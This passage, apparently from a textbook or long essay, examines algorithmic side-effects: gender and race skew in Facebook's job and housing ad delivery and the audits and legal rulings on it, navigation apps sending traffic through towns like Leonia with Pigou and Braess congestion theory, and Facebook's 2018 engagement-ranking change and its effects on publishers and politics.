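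Facebook's software could have learned this from early clicks or predicted it from the picture before anybody clicked. To find out which, Ali and colleagues made pictures of stereotypically male and female interests 98 percent transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture's data. In a test on all American adult users, about 60 percent of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures were men, compared with about 45 percent for the "female" ones. Viewers could not have caused this difference, since the advertisements looked identical to them. The software must have classified the pictures and chosen the audience accordingly.

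The researchers also ran realistic advertisements for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and targeted them all at the same audience.

- Over 90 percent of the people who saw the advertisements for lumber jobs were men.
- For supermarket cashiers, 85 percent were women.
- For taxi companies, about 75 percent were Black.

Ali and colleagues caution that other employers' advertisements for the same jobs might reach different audiences. Their results still complicate the earlier study. Lambrecht and Tucker showed that women were not less likely to click, but the auction uses the software's prediction of who will click. If the software wrongly predicted that a picture about science would appeal more to men, it would have undervalued the advertisement in auctions for women. Price and prediction could both have contributed to the gap, and the 191-country test cannot show how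 much each contributed.

### How an audit works without the code

Facebook could defend the job results by arguing that more men than women in the audience were qualified to cut timber. American law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications that a job requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an audit to test this defence on Facebook and LinkedIn, using only the access an ordinary advertiser has.

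The researchers advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications, at companies with different proportions of men and women in their workforces. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The two advertisements in a pair ran at the same time, with the same budget, to the same audience. If more men than women happened to be online, or if shops were bidding heavily to reach women that day, this would affect both advertisements equally. A difference between their audiences would therefore have to come from how the platform treated the two advertisements.

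LinkedIn reports the location of the people who see an advertisement, but not their sex. To infer viewers' sex, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded only men's records from half the counties and only women's from the other half, so a viewer's county revealed their sex. In some runs they swapped the halves, in case the counties differed.

To decide whether a difference could be chance, they calculated

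*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, *s* is the share in both together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the audiences. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty. In one LinkedIn run, 233 of 474 viewers of the Domino's advertisement were women, compared with 232 of 426 for Instacart. That is 49 percent against 54 percent, and *Z* is about 1.6, so the difference could easily be chance.

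Each pair ran three times on each platform. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant difference, always in the direction of the existing workforce. For the sales jobs, *Z* was 11 or more. On LinkedIn only one run in nine crossed the threshold, and only just, which is not surprising in nine tries. (LinkedIn also hid the location of a third or more of the viewers.)

Differences in qualifications therefore cannot explain Facebook's results, provided the paired jobs were as similar as they looked. Differences in interest still could, for example if more women want to deliver groceries than pizza and the software predicted this correctly. But a platform that shows vacancies mainly to the kind of people who already hold such jobs makes it harder for others to find out about them.

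The LinkedIn results are also relevant to whether the skew is a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues count a side-effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable, and LinkedIn seems to have delivered advertisements for the same vacancies without the skew.

### The American settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements, and the two sides settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also gave up a tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing one and agreed to build a "variance reduction system".

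Variance here does not have the meaning it had for designers of factory work. It measures how far the audience that sees an advertisement departs from the audience that could have seen it. For sex, the formula is

variance = ½ × (|*E*ₘ − *D*ₘ| + |*E*𝒻 − *D*𝒻|)

where *E* is a group's share of all the advertising that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days, and *D* is its share of the showings of this advertisement. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but women get 60 percent of the showings, the variance is 10 percent. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers.

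Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for sex in 91.7 percent of housing advertisements and for estimated race in 81.0 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would check the figures, and a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

The settlement did not cover job advertisements, but Meta volunteered to extend its changes to advertisements for jobs and credit (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

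*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the system on real advertisements. The researchers ran each advertisement twice, once normally and once labelled as housing, which switches the system on. None of the advertisements was for housing, so leaving the label off broke no rule. The variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10 percent in all of them with it, so the system did what the settlement required.

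As a side-effect, advertisements under the system reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per thousand people reached, on average. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Critics call this levelling down, because it reduces the difference between groups without giving more to the disadvantaged one.

This was avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

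The settlement's measure is a proxy because it counts showings instead of people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advertisement has a variance of zero even when a hundred men see it once each and one woman sees it a hundred times. The targets also count all advertisements equally, whatever their size. In a sample of American political advertisements, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the target for race without changing most showings. Imana and colleagues did not show that Meta had done this.

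The results were worse for job advertisements. The researchers ran the hair-product advertisement under each label and measured the share of Black people in the audience. It was 60 to 65 percent without the system and 43 to 44 percent with the housing label, which was close to their share of the eligible audience. It was still 55 to 60 percent with the job or credit label, so the voluntary extension changed little. One product and three audiences are limited evidence about the whole extension, but Meta has published no targets for job advertisements that would allow a better test.

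### The Dutch and French decisions

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had mainly shown advertisements for "typically female professions" to women, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint.

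The institute called this indirect discrimination, meaning that a practice looks neutral but puts one sex at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to refute it and failed to do so. This makes outside audits much more useful in law, because campaigners who cannot see the code need only show a skewed result, which the company must then explain.

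The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures against it. Meta had not shown that it did so.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that two French women's organisations and Global Witness had complained jointly. The watchdog recommended that Meta make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to say how. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said in a report carried by LexisNexis.

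### Who is responsible

Ali and colleagues quote Facebook's argument in an earlier lawsuit that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when" to publish their ads. The invisible pictures show that this was not true, because Facebook's software changed the audience even though the advertiser's instructions stayed the same.

Advertisers can affect the skew by choosing whether Facebook looks for people likely to respond or tries to reach as many people as possible. When Imana and colleagues chose to reach as many people as possible, the differences between paired jobs shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each kind of job. An employer who asks for likely applicants may therefore make the skew worse without knowing it, though the platform still decides how to predict who will apply.

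Responsibility for the price effect is harder to assign. A shop that bids more to show advertisements to women is looking for customers, and it would be odd to hold it responsible for who hears about engineering jobs. The careers website could have tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the advertisement because its rules against discrimination by advertisers forbid aiming job advertisements at one sex.

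So only the platform can see all the bids and adjust the outcome, and Meta has already adjusted bids to even out the audience for housing ads. Meta could object that it only passes on what other advertisers will pay and that an even audience costs more, and Lambrecht and Tucker accept that there may be a trade-off between reducing bias and allocating advertising efficiently. But this objection concerns who should pay for a more even audience. Meta can no longer call the skew unanticipated, because researchers have been publishing evidence of it since 2019. The Dutch institute's duty to monitor seems reasonable because it requires Meta to check who sees the job ads and act on what it finds, without anyone having to prove that Meta wanted fewer women to see them.

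## Navigation apps and the streets they send traffic through

A navigation app that sends drivers down a side street creates an externality for the people who live there, much as the shops' bids did for women who missed the careers advertisement. Drivers also impose externalities on each other. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) assumes that a driver will switch routes to save a minute even if this delays other people by an hour in total. Economists and mathematicians had worked out much of the theory before Waze or Google Maps existed.

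### How an app picks a route

A navigation app's map is a network of junctions joined by road segments, each with a travel time estimated from past traffic and the current speeds of users' phones. When a driver asks for directions, the software looks for the route with the shortest total time. If a queue has made the highway past a town take six minutes, while the streets through the town take four, the app will propose the streets. The total doesn't account for a school on those streets or the few seconds by which one more car delays each car behind it.

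Navigation companies do not publish their exact routing methods. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, list what is known about six services. TomTom's "fastest" option, for example, aims for the shortest travel time "while keeping the routes sensible", and its "eco" option trades time against fuel. They found no description for Google Maps.

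Waze began in 2009 with the aim of saving drivers five minutes on every trip, according to the architecture site urbanNext, and ten years later its motto was to "eliminate traffic". If the app saved its users five minutes each but made jams worse for everyone else, it would meet the first aim but not the second. The residents' complaints would not count as a failure under either aim.

### Why each driver's fastest route can slow everyone down

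In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou used an example of two roads to show that drivers who choose their own routes can split between them inefficiently. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x*/1,000 hours when *x* drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with 500 drivers and an hour with all 1,000.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and needs an hour. If 500 drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other 500 would need only half an hour. The average would be 45 minutes and nobody would be worse off. But this division won't last if drivers are free to choose, because anyone on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching.

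When all 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road, one who moves to the wide road gains nothing, but the other 999 each save 3.6 seconds, which adds up to almost exactly an hour. Each driver on the crowded road therefore delays the others by a total of about as long as the driver's own journey takes. This delay is an externality, and each person's share of it is too small to notice.

Pigou's name is also attached to the usual remedy, a toll equal to the delay that each driver causes. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the formula as

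toll = *f* × *ℓ*′(*f*)

where *f* is the traffic on a road in the best division and *ℓ*′(*f*) is the time that one more car adds for each driver. With 500 cars and a thousandth of an hour per car, the toll should be worth half an hour of a driver's time. The narrow road then costs half an hour of driving plus half an hour's worth of money, the same as the wide road, and nobody has a reason to switch. An app could try to get the same result without money by adding half an hour to the narrow road's time in its own calculations, as long as users put up with it.

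In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of cars on that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes each. Half the drivers take each route, so every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

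Now somebody opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so going through A is always a quicker way to reach B than the 45-minute road. For the same reason, everyone at A crosses to B to finish the journey. All 4,000 drivers end up on the same route, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

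The link would lower the average travel time slightly, to 64.7 minutes, if exactly 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes. But those 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5. Drivers whose app kept giving them a slower route would have good reason to try another app.

An app can have the effect of a new link without anyone building one, because it shows strangers a shortcut that only locals knew.

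### How much worse selfish routing can be

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, drivers who each take their quickest route together spend at most 4/3 of the smallest possible total travel time, however large the network. The ratio is exactly 4/3 in Pigou's example (60 minutes against 45) and about 1.24 in Braess's. They also mention that the same outcome arises when software picks the quickest path for each user.

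The limit of one third on the extra time uncoordinated drivers spend doesn't apply in real cities, because travel times on real roads don't rise linearly with traffic. A few more cars can turn a road near its capacity from slow to blocked. Selfish drivers' total time can exceed the best possible by any factor if travel times rise steeply enough. If the travel time in hours on the narrow road in Pigou's example is the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, selfish choice still gives everyone an hour's trip, while the best division of drivers averages about 17 minutes. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos proved only a weaker guarantee, that selfish drivers never spend more total time than twice as many drivers would if routed optimally.

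The basic model also assumes that the number of trips is fixed, that traffic is steady, and that each driver knows every travel time exactly and makes up a negligible part of the flow. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) explains that the limit for linear roads rises from 4/3 to 5/2 when there are a few large players instead. The total includes only the time of people in cars.

The theorem's biggest limitation for judging apps, though, is that it compares selfish drivers with perfectly coordinated ones. Drivers were already selfish before they had apps, but they had worse information, which sent some of them down longer roads by mistake and may have spread the traffic out. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes several models in which widespread app use makes a network less efficient, but whether this happens in a given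 city depends on its roads.

### Simulated rush hours

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because nobody can observe the same rush hour both with and without navigation apps. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their CO₂ emissions. Users whom the app moved off their original route saved 12.5 and 3.4 percent, respectively. The comparison covers only vehicles that followed the app, so these averages leave out any delay to other drivers.

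The Salt Lake City figures also date from the pandemic, and the researchers expected greater savings once congestion returned. Cornacchia and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from six real services, raising the share of drivers who followed the advice from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge. In heavy traffic, a few app users generally reduced emissions. As their number grew, the benefit often levelled off and in some cases reversed.

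| At full adoption, compared with none | Florence | Milan | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the number of road segments in use | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of emissions on highways and main arteries | 36%, up from 18% | 26%, up from 10% | 34%, up from 26% |

The same app could lower emissions in one city and raise them in another. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption. In Rome, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions above the level without apps, and Bing Maps raised them by as much as 9.1 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services moved Milan's traffic onto major roads with room to spare, but moved Rome's traffic onto roads that were already busy. TomTom's eco-routing followed the same pattern, since a route that saves fuel for one driver may not save any once thousands of others take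 it.

*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports a similar pattern from another model, in which traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 percent of drivers followed live routing. The thresholds differ between studies, cities and apps, so they matter less than the general pattern that traffic improves as more drivers follow live routing, up to a point, and then worsens.

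The simulated traffic moved towards main roads, which does not necessarily contradict the complaints about side streets. Cornacchia and colleagues deliberately requested routes based on typical traffic instead of live conditions, so their simulated apps could not reroute drivers around a queue that had formed that morning, which is what residents complain about. The researchers expect live feedback between traffic and advice to concentrate cars further, much as feedback between users and rankings can do in social media feeds. It could instead spread cars on to small streets.

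### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York, and drivers had used it as a detour for decades. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the town's police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps for steering thousands of cars a day through it. This police estimate doesn't show how many of the drivers would have come without the apps. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists harms to residents from such traffic besides delay: noise, pollution, danger outside schools, blocked access to hospitals, and wear on roads that local people pay to repair.

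Rowe had only 18 officers. In January 2018 Leonia banned non-residents without business in the town from 60 of its streets during rush hours, with a $200 fine. The ban calmed the traffic, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), but shops complained of losing customers. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reported that by February the town was preparing friendlier signs.

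Jacqueline Rosa, who drove home through Leonia every day, sued the town, and the state's transport department joined the case. On 30 August 2018 a judge declared the ban void because the closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The town passed two new ordinances within three weeks. One covered streets away from Grand Avenue. The other covered streets that met state roads, and Leonia planned to submit it to the department.

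The town's lawyer said that nobody had ever enforced the original ban, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. Yet traffic had calmed. The signs may have deterred some drivers, but CBS News mentions another likely cause: Waze and other apps were showing the streets as closed to non-locals. The judge ordered Leonia to tell the app companies that the streets were open. If the closures shown in the apps were the main reason traffic calmed, Leonia had changed the software's recommendations by changing one of its inputs, without needing access to the software itself.

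### Changing the route from outside

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues had this kind of intervention in mind in *POTs* (2018). They argue that researchers who study algorithmic fairness often look for bias in a system's outputs and trust the provider to correct it. But a navigation app can treat all its users equally and still congest a town's streets.

To define an externality for software, they imagine a well-meaning provider that looks for the settings with the greatest social benefit, among those that strike an efficient balance with its own gain. The provider has only an estimate of that benefit. It chooses settings *θ*\*, whereas with the true benefit function, *B*, it would have chosen *θ*°. The externality is

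Δ*B* = *B*(*θ*\*) − *B*(*θ*°)

and it is harmful when it is negative. Suppose a route through a town saves 1,000 drivers two minutes each, and costs the residents as much as 3,000 minutes of delay. A provider that counts only its users sees a gain of 2,000 minutes and recommends the route. The true result is a loss of 1,000 minutes compared with leaving the drivers on the highway, so Δ*B* is −1,000. For one class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that the harm grows roughly with the square of a small error in the estimate, so doubling the error quadruples the harm.

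In practice nobody has the true function, and people will disagree about how many minutes of driving a quiet street is worth. Kulynych and colleagues admit that no function can capture everything people need. The definition is still useful because it distinguishes a provider that doesn't know about the residents from one that knows but has no incentive to act. A provider may also care but lack the resources to check the peculiarities of every street.

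In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) propose that the quantity the software minimises should include a penalty for harm to outsiders and a credit for benefits to them. Regulators can encourage this with taxes or subsidies, but somebody with power over the software has to set the penalty. Nokhiz et al. also object to treating all "unintended consequences" as one category, because the remedy depends on who was affected and whether the cause was ignorance, error or a preference for short-term goals.

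Kulynych and colleagues instead propose protective optimization technologies (POTs), tools that affected people can use without the provider's help. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), a forerunner of their paper, calls them defences "from the outside". Uber drivers, for instance, have switched off their apps together so that the pricing system registers a shortage and raises fares. Researchers have shown how fake devices can simulate a traffic jam and keep Waze from sending cars into a town.

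For Leonia, they designed a less deceptive method, in which the town slows its own streets with speed bumps, stop signs or lower speed limits. Their program looks for the shortest total length of street to slow so that every route through town takes at least as long as the highway. In their model of Leonia, with 251 junctions and 661 road segments, Waze starts sending drivers through town when the highway speed drops below about 31 mph. If the town can make segments take up to 25 percent longer to drive, this threshold falls to 26 mph, and with up to 75 percent it falls to 19 mph. For Lieusaint, a larger town in France, the 75 percent option lowers the threshold from 16 mph to about 10 mph.

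These results come from a model that assumes Waze always prefers the quicker route. Kelcie Ralph, a planner at Rutgers University, similarly suggested during the dispute, in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), that narrower streets, diverters and one-way systems would make apps less likely to send drivers along the route.

This protection slows residents' own trips, and it slowed them more in Lieusaint than in Leonia. The method also stops working when the highway comes to a standstill, because the route through town is then faster whatever the town does to its streets.

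### Where the cars go instead

Kulynych and colleagues concede that slowing one town's streets will probably send the cars somewhere else. Neighbouring towns would then have reason to respond with speed bumps and road closures of their own, and the paper warns that the people with the most knowledge and resources will win such an arms race. A poor town next to a rich one could end up with both towns' traffic.

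But moving traffic from one road to another can change the total harm. In Braess's network, closing the link shortens everyone's journey by 15 minutes, including for drivers who wanted to use it. In Pigou's, closing the wide road changes nothing at first, but it would rule out the 45-minute solution. Whether closing Leonia's streets helped or harmed drivers overall therefore depends on the surrounding roads, and neither the town nor its opponents had shown which it did. Rosa's complaint that she was stuck in New York traffic without the side streets shows that some people were worse off, but not whether drivers were worse off overall.

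A town council is badly placed to make that judgement because it answers only to its own residents. This is an argument for the rule that defeated Leonia, which requires state approval for local measures that affect a state highway. The rule gives a body responsible for the whole road system a chance to weigh the harm to other drivers. The approval process could still undervalue residents' interests, since the criteria are safety and "the expedition of traffic on the public highways".

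### Routing that counts other drivers' delay

Another objection is that apps relieve congestion, so a town that fights them may do more damage than it prevents. Apps also have some positive externalities. In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng compared 128 American public transport systems as Google Maps added live tracking of their vehicles. Ridership per person was 14 percent higher three years later, and survey data suggest that commuters had switched from cars. Unlike most findings on apps, this effect was measured. Fewer cars benefit anyone who lives near a busy road.

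Google's estimates for its fuel-saving routes are harder to interpret. ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions* reports that the routes helped 45 million users in September 2025 and saved an estimated 2.1 million litres of fuel, which is less than 0.05 litres per user.

Several simulations suggest that navigation apps could do more good if they counted the delay each driver causes. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that central routing would save significant time with only moderate weight on the social good. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that coordinated routing eased the worst hotspots in a model of New York. In *Routing Around the Queue* (2026), sending cars onto a bypass 6 percent longer than the direct road helped the whole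 fleet in heavy traffic, when the time on the direct road had risen from 161 to 339 seconds. It made no measurable difference in light traffic.

Google published the first large trial on real roads in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The company chose about 100 congested road segments in each of ten American cities and made them look slower to the routing software than they were. This works like Pigou's toll, except that drivers pay nothing. Drivers who had an alternative with a similar travel time, on similar types of road, were more likely to be given that route. Fewer than 2 percent of trips changed.

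For six months, Google switched entire cities between the old and new routing from day to day. If it had randomly assigned individual trips instead, drivers in the comparison group would also have benefited from the emptier roads, making the effect look smaller than it was. On the selected segments, speeds rose by about 2 percent and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at peak times. A 0.35 percent increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip. Arora and Kreidieh extrapolated from these small changes to estimate savings of thousands of tons of greenhouse gases per city per year.

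The trial weakens the assumption that providers can't or won't deal with externalities, and non-users also benefited. It partly answers the objection about shifted harm, because roads that took on more cars still had higher average speeds. But the outcomes Arora and Kreidieh report, speeds and fuel use, matter mostly to drivers and the climate. In Atlanta, the new routing moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Each road got only a little more traffic, but the people living there had no more say than Leonia's residents had.

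Google could add a similar penalty to residential streets, and towns could ask it to. Drivers would lose little if they had another route of about the same length. Near the George Washington Bridge they may have no such route, so someone would have to decide whether the cars should wait on the highway or in the town.

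## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

The people who supply posts on social media adapt to the ranking software, whereas a navigation app changes which roads drivers take but not the roads themselves. When a platform changes how it ranks posts, publishers and politicians change what they write, which changes the posts the software has to rank. This makes the side-effects of a ranking hard to predict, and hard to measure even with a good experiment.

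Before platforms had ranking software, users saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts by engagement. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on or linger over each post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Engagement is a proxy for what users value, much as spending was a proxy for illness in the health-care score.

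### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook would give a higher rank to posts from friends and family and to posts that start conversations, such as a friend's request for advice. Publishers would lose some of their audience. Mosseri added that goading people into commenting did not count as meaningful, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it.

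Zuckerberg cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. People were also writing fewer posts about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The change was therefore intended both to improve users' well-being and to revive engagement, and at first the company did not have to choose between these goals.

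Facebook staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they did it, using documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen's lawyers gave to Congress. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, not just what they find meaningful.

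In simplified form, a post's score was

score = closeness × sum of (weight × number of interactions)

with a separate weight for each kind of interaction. Closeness was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The table applies the weights from early 2018 to two invented posts, a friend's holiday photo and a news article about a political quarrel. It assumes that interactions between friends count in full and that all the interactions with the article are between strangers.

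| | Weight | Friend's photo | News article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 8 hearts | 30 angry faces |
| Reshares without added text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| "Significant" comments | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Points before closeness | | 260 | 1,120 |
| Closeness | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 260 | 336 |

The article scores higher, although fewer people respond to it and the formula cuts the points for strangers' responses by 70 percent. Comments supply 900 of its 1,120 points. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so an insult could easily qualify. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the document contained no mention of asking people about the content of posts or comments.

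### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care were hardly spreading. Peretti's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

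In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook's researchers described complaints from political parties about the change to the feed's ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

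Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that whether a post mentioned opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. A party that tracked its own engagement figures could therefore learn that the formula rewarded attacks on opponents, without seeing the formula.

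These complaints come from people with an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a political party that runs a nasty campaign would rather blame an algorithm than itself. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made people angry under any ranking. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while BuzzFeed lost 13 percent. These figures also seem to contradict the complaints, but Facebook was showing less from publishers in general. A divisive article could therefore do worse than it would have in 2017 and still do better than the same publisher's article about animals, and an editor deciding what to commission would use the second comparison.

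### What the staff found and proposed

Facebook's own data supported Peretti. In November 2018 a researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative article might attract both, but either way publishers looking for clicks had an incentive to publish provocative articles. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear "to be aligned with our mission". Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in surveys that summer many users said their feeds had got worse.

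The change also achieved some of Facebook's aims. The number of comments fell more slowly, more people used the site each day, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

Staff proposed several corrections. One was to reduce the boost for "downstream" interactions, which favored posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In early tests, reducing the boost for posts about politics and health slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend it to other subjects. Facebook had introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) score as a measure of something good for users, but by 2020 Zuckerberg was using it to decide whether to fix the harm it did. According to Stepanov's note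 of the meeting, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

The weights of the reaction emojis went through a similar process. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that in 2019 Facebook dropped at the last moment a proposal to lower them. In 2020 it cut the angry face to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero from about October. A staff document from that July mentions asking the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In the example above, giving the angry face a weight of zero lowers the article's score from 336 to 291, which is still higher than the photo's because most of the article's points come from comments.

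Facebook could revise the formula quickly when it reduced usage. In April 2018 staff noticed that the formula was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would mix in more video. Facebook didn't make the first changes for politics until 2020. The difference is partly understandable, since a company can count its daily users but has to judge which posts are harmful, and people will accuse it of bias. Senior Republicans had complained in person about the new ranking in June 2018. Still, the order in which Facebook acted suggests that engagement was the more important of the two functions.

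Facebook did not dispute the documents in its replies. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had a team to limit this. A spokeswoman told Metz that the score was not a "sea change", because Facebook already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests on some users before the launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is surely right, but it does not address the parties' complaint, which was only that the ranking change had made their politics nastier.

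James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people together and that the platform had become too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire. His explanation is believable for January 2018, although Mosseri's warning about goading shows that Facebook expected some publishers to tailor their posts to the formula. It is no longer a good explanation from November 2018 onwards, because staff had by then described the side-effect in writing.

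### Switching the ranking off, and on

The documents describe what Facebook's staff and customers believed. Experiments have tested separately whether engagement ranking changes what users think, and most of them measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Researchers often measure this by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards a party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

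The largest early test took place during the 2020 American election, with results published in 2023. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw a different mix of political posts and used the platforms less, but up to three months later their polarisation and political attitudes had not measurably changed. Related experiments that removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on polarisation either.

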